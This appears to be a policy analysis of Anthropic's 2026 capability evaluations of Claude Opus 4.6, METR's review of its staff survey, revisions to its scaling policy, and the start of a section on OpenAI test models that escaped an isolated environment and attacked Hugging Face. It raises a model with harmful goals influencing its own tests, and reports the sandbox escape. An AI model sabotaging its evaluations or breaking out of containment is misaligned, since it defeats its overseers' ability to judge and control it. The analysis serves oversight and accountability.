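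The most worrying result was on speeding up low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it at most 190 times faster with the standard scaffold, but 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that the available tools were holding the model back. If so, a model could cross the threshold months after its release, without further training, because someone built a better scaffold for it.

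Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6 extensively in the model's own evaluation, to debug the testing software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence the tests of its abilities. It didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of such goals, but it warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

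Tests for other dangers were also becoming less useful. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, when given 30 attempts at each. It was also the first Claude model to pass the lower cut-off on all six short computing tasks about pathogens.

Anthropic could still run trials with people for biological weapons, but it changed a cut-off in one of them. In this trial, biologists with doctorates wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and assessors counted their critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles in a real laboratory.

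The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the model would have passed under either cut-off. But the group using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, which was fairly close to the old cut-off and is far from the new one. The change may well be correct, but it makes it easier for later models to pass.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic had already used a staff survey as additional evidence in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 "just barely reached" the cut-offs on the automated tests. None of the eighteen participants, who were among the heaviest users of Claude's coding tool, thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

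Three months later, the survey was the main evidence. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles. It reasoned that the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people need experience with a model to judge it well. Both concerns are fair, but the change makes it hard to compare the two surveys.

The sixteen participants judged whether better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

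Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several of them had given other answers that didn't fit with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

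Checking inconsistent answers is good practice, but Anthropic describes following up only with people whose answers suggested danger. Some of the eleven others may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. If Anthropic corrected mistakes only in the answers that suggested danger, the result would be biased towards "unlikely" even if everyone involved was honest.

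Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would indicate that a model had reached the threshold. It "would broadly expect" such a model to get many positive answers across most or all areas of Anthropic's research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whom the survey was meant to inform, and the chief executive could decide after seeing the answers whether five out of sixteen would count as many.

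In their written comments, participants thought that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Some also reported that, with some help, it sometimes finished a week of an entry-level researcher's work in less than a day. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so at least half thought it had doubled their output or more.

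Anthropic also looked at how staff used Claude in practice and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is arguably better evidence than the survey, because it concerns what the model did rather than what people expected of it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of these tasks there were or describe any of them.

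The company wrote that it was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", and that near-future models would very probably be able to cross the threshold.

### How much a unanimous survey can show

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what such a survey could establish at best. Suppose Anthropic had picked fifteen employees at random and all of them had answered "below 50%". If a share q of all staff would have answered otherwise, the chance of picking fifteen people who all say "below 50%" is (1 − q)^15. That chance is 5% when

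q = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

Anthropic could then have been 95% confident that no more than about 18% of its staff would have answered otherwise. To bring this figure down to 5%, it would have needed 59 people who all gave the same answer. The real survey was weaker than this hypothetical one because Anthropic didn't choose the participants at random and five of them had first given a different answer.

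Even in the imaginary survey, the 18% is an upper limit on the share of employees who think the model probably has the ability, not on the chance that it does. Each of the fifteen could put that chance at 40% and still truthfully answer "below 50%". Anthropic would then report that nobody believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even though, if the fifteen were right, there would be a 40% chance that it could.

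Anthropic would have to ask a different question to solve this. Asking more people wouldn't help, since a thousand employees who all estimated 40% would also answer unanimously.

### The report Anthropic wrote anyway

A wrong answer would have mattered less because Anthropic had already promised, when it released Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. In these reports, Anthropic argues that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly working against the company, and it holds them to the standard that AI R&D-4 requires. It made the promise to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to comply with its policy.

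Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the launch. It redacted some passages that it thought would reveal commercial secrets or help people misuse the model. With this report and ASL-3 security, the company had done roughly what its policy would have required if all sixteen employees had said yes.

This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and it resembles the precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4. It also makes the survey slightly odd, since Anthropic put a lot of weight on a conclusion that changed little about how it treated the model. The conclusion mattered more when Anthropic used it to support a broader claim about risk.

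### What METR was allowed to see

Anthropic made that claim in its first Risk Report, also from February 2026. It argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Because most of the automated tests were saturated, this argument again rested mainly on the survey.

METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a confidential document with the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

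METR also had material from its earlier review of the sabotage risk report, including answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of the report for that review (METR, 2026). But METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The reviewers began work on 6 March. They sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. One covered the Risk Report as it stood, and the other took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both on 8 May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6.

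Anthropic and METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic checked the reviews before publication. It could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so. Anthropic made no redactions. It could also have vetoed publication, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. METR wants to remove this general veto in future.

A veto seriously weakens an independent review, since the reviewer knows that the company can suppress an unwelcome result. Anthropic reduced this danger by allowing METR to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR also published some fairly harsh criticism, which suggests that the veto didn't intimidate it much.

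### METR's objections

METR rated an objection as significant if it introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion, and as minor if it was unlikely to change anything important.

| Objection | Rating | METR's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant | The answers are compatible with any probability from 0% to 50% |
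| Employees may misjudge what AI does for their work | Significant | METR's own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of such estimates, especially about what better tools could get out of an unfamiliar model |
| The report considered only full automation | Significant | Progress could speed up massively if AI did all the experiments and people only set the direction |
| The report used AI research to stand for all research | Significant | Anthropic hadn't argued explicitly that dangerous automation would come to AI research before other fields |
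| Only sixteen people took part | Minor | A small sample is weaker evidence |
| The wording could steer people | Minor | The title and introduction mentioned the safety level at stake, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" |
| Anthropic followed up with employees who had given worrying answers | Minor | People may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than in a survey |

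The first objection is the most damaging and would have been the easiest to prevent. METR suggests adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. Either change would have taken a few minutes and let Anthropic learn whether its staff thought the danger was remote or just less likely than not.

The ratings for wording and follow-ups look generous when the two are considered together. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on whether to rule the higher safety level in or out. Anyone who answered "likely" therefore knew that the answer might create work for colleagues, and then received a message asking what they had meant. METR saw no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone, but it based this view only on Anthropic's summaries.

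Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR also found in its original review that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but someone who misunderstood the question didn't answer no to it. METR proposed saying that one participant hadn't answered directly and that the other fifteen, after the follow-ups, had put the chance below 50%.

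The Risk Report also left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements in the survey question, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR dropped both complaints from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, but it recommends that people read the original.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR (2026) states that, on the evidence in the original Risk Report alone, it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion, but it agreed that the risk was very low. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in the months since the model's public release, nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

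In correspondence, Anthropic gave METR better evidence than it had published: an analysis of how staff used the model, results from an index of AI capabilities, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material meaningful but still needed outside evidence before it could call the risk very low. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical.

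Much of the reassuring evidence, including months of uneventful public use, also came after Anthropic decided to release the model. In February, its leaders had saturated tests, a flawed survey, and their colleagues' experience of the model. As far as anyone can tell, they were right, but the same method could easily have given the same answer about a more capable model.

### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

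Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026, the same month it released Opus 4.6. The current wording of the threshold, in version 3.4 from July, no longer mentions entry-level researchers. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if it determines that either of two conditions is met.

The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This is much more demanding than doing one junior employee's job.

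The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

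Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

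This threshold is closer to the old AI R&D-5 than to AI R&D-4. A model could now replace every entry-level researcher at Anthropic without crossing it, as long as overall progress didn't double. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements.

Even so, there is a good argument for the change. METR had objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, and a threshold based on pace covers that possibility. The new threshold is also based directly on what Anthropic is worried about, instead of using one type of job as a stand-in.

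### The estimates approach the line

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it described in April 2026. The old tests were no longer useful by then. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a set of unofficial notes on the system cards, records that Mythos Preview made the low-level code 399 times faster with the standard scaffold, while Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster.

For the new threshold, Anthropic tracks its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. If that number rises twice as fast as it used to, the pace of progress has doubled by this measure.

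According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. The company kept its risk rating at "low". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) judged that it did so with "noticeably less conviction" than before.

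The next estimates were higher. In September, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.) The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times. Both figures are below two, but the Opus 5.5 figure is a minimum, and Anthropic would need a maximum to rule out a doubling.

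On 5 November METR published its review of the same section of the August report. Its staff had been at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and interviews with researchers. They found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

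METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, mostly through researchers using models as assistants rather than models working alone.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have "already been crossed". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, was more cautious. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

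### Whether the new measure needs less judgement

The index clearly improves on the survey in one way, because it can produce a result the company doesn't want. In August, Anthropic believed it was below the line, but within three months METR had used the company's own figures to estimate that Anthropic was roughly at the line. The result also surprised METR's team, which, according to thezvi, hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

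Staff opinion has meanwhile become even less useful. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, although the index had only roughly doubled its pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered them with little effort.

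But even with a measured rate, someone at Anthropic has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, as they did with Opus 4.6, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes two. Under the policy, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic determines that it is, and the policy doesn't specify how certain the company must be of a doubling.

The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's rule refers to its fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the recent acceleration looks larger than it should. But employees were already using Claude heavily by late 2025, so the earlier period may include some help from AI, which would make the acceleration look too small.

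The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on the messier parts of research. The result also depends on which models are included. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders don't have the scores for these models, so they can't repeat the calculation.

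They can't examine most of METR's other reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to Infobae, METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the removed evidence included much of the basis for the 80% estimate. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

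McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This concern is reasonable and will probably get stronger as the acceleration does. In May, the public could read METR's objections to a weak survey in full, but by November, when Anthropic was using much better evidence, outsiders could see much less of it.

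Anthropic also publishes an index of how far it has automated its research, based on ratings by its own models. A model can rate far more work than people could, and may apply the same standard more consistently than sixteen employees. But Claude might systematically overrate or underrate its own contribution, and the index could also change when a new model takes over the rating, even if the research hasn't changed. Anthropic had warned about a more serious version of this problem when it used Opus 4.6 to debug that model's own tests. It said a model with harmful goals could interfere with the evidence people use to judge it. Having people rate a random sample of the same work, without seeing Claude's ratings, would catch some of these errors.

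## Anthropic in 2026: a pause commitment removed and a model withheld

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to stop training and releasing models that it couldn't make safe enough. In April it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, although the new policy didn't require this.

### The old promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) centers on "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy also explains what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready.

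Anthropic would start with temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. It could block some of the model's answers, send questions on dangerous subjects to a weaker model, or keep the weights on an isolated network. If that wasn't enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete weights it couldn't protect. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until Anthropic had ASL-3 security. Anthropic expected to need these drastic steps rarely, but it promised to prepare its staff for possible pauses.

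The promise had gaps. Once security was in place, Anthropic could continue training even if its filters against misuse weren't ready. Anthropic also hadn't defined the ASL-4 safeguards that more dangerous models would need. The footnote mentioned earlier also let it lower its safeguards because of a competitor.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this exception to the first version of the policy. Under that version, released in 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

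Even so, precise rules made some failures visible. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the lapses the company admitted in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

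### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; a pause in training if security is missing | No fixed consequence |
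| Models can significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic must have ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 safeguards or improve on them |
| Models can dramatically speed up AI research | Anthropic must have at least ASL-4 security, which protects against theft by states | Anthropic recommends protection against states to the whole industry, and plans its own research projects on security |
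| Models can automate sophisticated hacking | Anthropic studies the danger but sets no threshold | No threshold |

Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but, as Williams and Freund stress, didn't weaken any safeguard it already had. They add that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own, more modest plans.

Anthropic replaced some of the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it can't reach them.

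In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal jailbreaking method that would get past its chemical and biological filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. The programme pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, staff built an automated system, compared it with bounties the company had run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October.

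This was a good goal because it was difficult and specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it. But the company also ran the comparison and graded the result itself. An easier goal was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic had done so by 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the new policy, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

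The other main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Under version 3.0, a report covers all public models, plus any internal models that could pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body of trustees, must approve it too. In that case, Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

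Version 2.2 attached similar duties to the exception in its footnote. The new version is stricter about changes to the policy, because version 2.2 required Anthropic only to consult the trustees about them.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

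If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer has a significant lead.

It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make such an argument. In that case it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

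Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't the sole leader and its competitors aren't all careful. A secretive competitor would have the same effect, because Anthropic needs strong evidence that all of them are careful. The company admits that it will often lack this evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, regards these promises mainly as a statement of intent. He didn't want Anthropic to promise a pause whenever it lacked evidence about its competitors, since this might force it to make a sacrifice that nobody thought would help. His concern is reasonable, but as a result the promises are least likely to apply in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skimp on safety.

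Anthropic makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Anthropic says it is working towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports by outside experts, but it has committed to a review in only a few situations.

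| Situation | Is a review mandatory? |
|---|---|
| The report covers a highly capable model, and the public version is significantly redacted | Yes, by at least one outside reviewer |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review of all or part of a report | Yes, since 29 April 2026, but the review may be private |
| Any other Risk Report | No |
| Roughly once a year, whatever the reports contain | Yes, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |

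METR's review of the February report was therefore voluntary. A review wouldn't be mandatory even for a highly capable model if Anthropic redacted little of its report. A lightly redacted report would give readers more to judge, but they still couldn't question staff or examine the company's data.

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so that decision is less concentrated. A report qualifies if the missing information would prevent a reader from meaningfully judging Anthropic's conclusions.

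The written rules for a full review are good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with people there. They receive almost everything, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. In METR's first review, by contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But under the new rules, reviewers should comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report, and they may receive it up to a week after the board does. A review could therefore arrive after the executives have approved a model.

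Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave the trustees the power to request a review. It also requires Anthropic to get the trustees' approval of the reviewers, whereas previously it only had to consult the trustees. This is probably the most useful change since February, because a body other than management can now start a review and reject a reviewer who seems too friendly to the company. However, the public might never hear about a private review.

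The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists and lets several reviewers divide a report, as long as together they see all of it. But Anthropic now has to show the full report to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance, whom it had presented as a check on excessive redaction. Two hundred people is still a lot, though the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic chooses them.

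Version 3.0 also called for "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each report. The current text requires comprehensive internal feedback but does not require it to come from separate reviewers.

In July Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated research. The threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might continue. That is fair if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but the threshold also determines when outside review becomes mandatory and when the promises about competitors take effect, so a narrower definition postpones both.

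### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

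Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, also argues that the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. Staff generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting model weights against state-backed attacks. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance models would need this protection within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it by then without a pause that might last for years, or restrictions with much the same effect.

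A commitment to pause at a risk threshold gives a company a strong reason to conclude that its models are still below it. Williams and Freund describe this as a perverse incentive that could give a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic may be more honest about danger if admitting it has less serious consequences.

Karnofsky thinks requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and gives the ASL-3 filters as an example. Researchers had to invent the filters, engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without a policy that required it.

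That example supports demanding rules as much as flexible ones. Anthropic had promised not to release a sufficiently dangerous model without these protections, and it then produced them. Karnofsky would answer that a team can invent a filter in months but can't make a fast-moving company secure against the best-resourced governments in the same time. He is probably right, but Anthropic could have removed the impossible requirement and kept fixed consequences for missing the achievable ones.

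Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. In their view, Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep it but later use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because they would rather have a company that is honest about its constraints than one that makes promises it won't keep.

They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises. For example, it could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither promise would have needed a competitor's cooperation, and each would have been a small burden compared with a pause.

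### The objections

Many people had taken the pause commitment to be binding. In an exchange with Karnofsky after the change, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that he had never considered pausing alone a main goal of such policies. He does wish the original policy had looked less like a unilateral promise. Williams and Freund are firmer, writing that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

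The timing makes this harder to excuse. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. That May, Anthropic published version 2.2 with its "public commitment" still at the top. For a year, outsiders relied on a promise that one of the company's main advisers on the policy was trying to remove. Companies are entitled to debate their rules in private, but Anthropic could have told readers it was reconsidering this one.

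Critics also object that a company hasn't committed itself if it can rewrite a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answers that the revision took a year of hard work, so Anthropic can't change its policy on a whim. But all the obstacles were internal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees, without needing the agreement of any regulator or customer.

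Karnofsky says that Anthropic's reason for the change was not that its current models had become too dangerous. Even if that is true, the old rules were about to become more demanding. In the same month, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one of the thresholds. Outsiders get little assurance from a rule that the company removes just as it starts to matter.

Another critic attacked the idea that a careful developer should keep up with careless ones, arguing that companies aren't careful by nature and that one moving as fast as its most reckless competitor has stopped being careful. This goes a little too far, because two companies can release models at the same speed with very different safeguards. But the critic does expose a weakness in Anthropic's argument, since any developer could consider itself the responsible one and use that as a reason not to slow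 down.

Williams and Freund also disagree with Karnofsky about what a lone pause would achieve. They think it would be a credible warning that might push others to act, and that admitting unacceptable risk in a Risk Report while justifying a release wouldn't have the same effect. Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and encouraged its competitors. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them in advance.

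This is hard to settle without an example of a leading company stopping for a long time at great cost. Williams and Freund worry less about the lost promise than some critics do, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their doubt is a fair defence of the change, but it also suggests the old promise was worth much less than it appeared.

They are more concerned that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding Risk Reports or Roadmaps. They also argue that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation than it has so far.

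### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its own judgement when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Version 3.1 of the policy, which took effect on 2 April, kept the appendix of Anthropic's competitor commitments, the only provisions that oblige the company to delay a model. These commitments apply once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. In August, the company still did not believe that its research had reached the doubled pace that the threshold requires.

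The policy's rules on biological weapons didn't require Anthropic to withhold the model either. They called for safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, which the company already used for models on general sale. The model's hacking ability couldn't have triggered any requirement, because the policy has no threshold for it.

Version 2.2 listed hacking as a danger to study and mentioned "tiered access controls or phased deployments" as possible responses to models with advanced hacking abilities. Soon after removing that passage, Anthropic held a model back from the general public, which is close to a phased deployment.

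The new policy did allow the decision. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even if no rule required a pause. The company said this had been true under version 3.0 too, but readers had found the wording unclear.

Withholding a model makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but the model can still speed up AI research or sabotage work if staff use it inside the company. Anthropic's employees had enough experience with Mythos Preview for the company to survey them about its research ability. The written policy addresses the risks of internal use better than a decision not to sell the model, because it requires Risk Reports to cover sufficiently dangerous internal models.

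Nathan Calvin later criticised Anthropic over a draft bill it had shared with Congress, and listed the loss of its unilateral commitments, including the pause, among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei responded with a list of Anthropic's costly safety decisions, which included "delaying Mythos", the withheld model, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each decision on his list. Thezvi doesn't think any of the decisions was a scheme, and he agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making them. But he believes other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

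The main difficulty with giving Anthropic credit for an unwritten decision is that outsiders can't tell from the result why it was made. Customers could confirm that they couldn't buy Mythos Preview, but a company may also hold back a model because it is too expensive to run or because the product isn't finished. Readers of the policy had no published standard for deciding whether Anthropic's stated reason was sufficient.

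They also had no standard for deciding when the delay should end. Anthropic released Mythos-class models more widely in June. The policy set no conditions for withholding Mythos Preview, so no one could use it to judge whether the reasons for withholding the model still applied.

On 26 May, shortly before that wider release, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help teams make weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. The new wording is stricter in that it covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is harder than "significantly help".

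The dates alone are weak evidence that this change was connected with the June release. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to extend its safeguards to more uses and share policy recommendations on the most worrying threats, but not to withhold a model.

The change to the pause commitment is much easier to check, because Anthropic publishes the old versions of its policy and readers can see exactly which words it removed. But nobody can check whether the old commitment would have made Anthropic pause, because the company removed it before it had to make that decision.

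### More delays without a rule

In November 2026 Anthropic announced further restrictions on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and recently paused general releases of new frontier models.

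*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) classes these measures as voluntary actions. Amodei argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic's recent record shows more evidence of willingness to do this than of any requirement to.

The waiting period is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry. It will prevent a new model from immediately working on its successor, and Anthropic may lengthen it. But outsiders would find it hard to check, because it governs how employees use a model inside the company.

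Anthropic says the training delay let it move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

These delays weaken the claim that competition prevents a leading developer from slowing down alone, but they don't refute it. Six weeks is much shorter than the years Karnofsky feared, and competitive pressure may have eased a little because OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

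Part of the written policy may also have come into force. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, says the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is thin evidence, but if the report is right and refers to the threshold for automated research, Anthropic will have to commission an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers the models concerned. It will also have to decide whether it has enough evidence about its competitors to trigger either of its promises to delay.

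## OpenAI in 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the rewriting of its framework

OpenAI also held models back in 2026 when no published rule clearly required it, but only after one of its safety tests had gone badly wrong. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had few rules for tests of this kind, and within weeks the company announced that it would rewrite the framework.

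### The breach and its discovery

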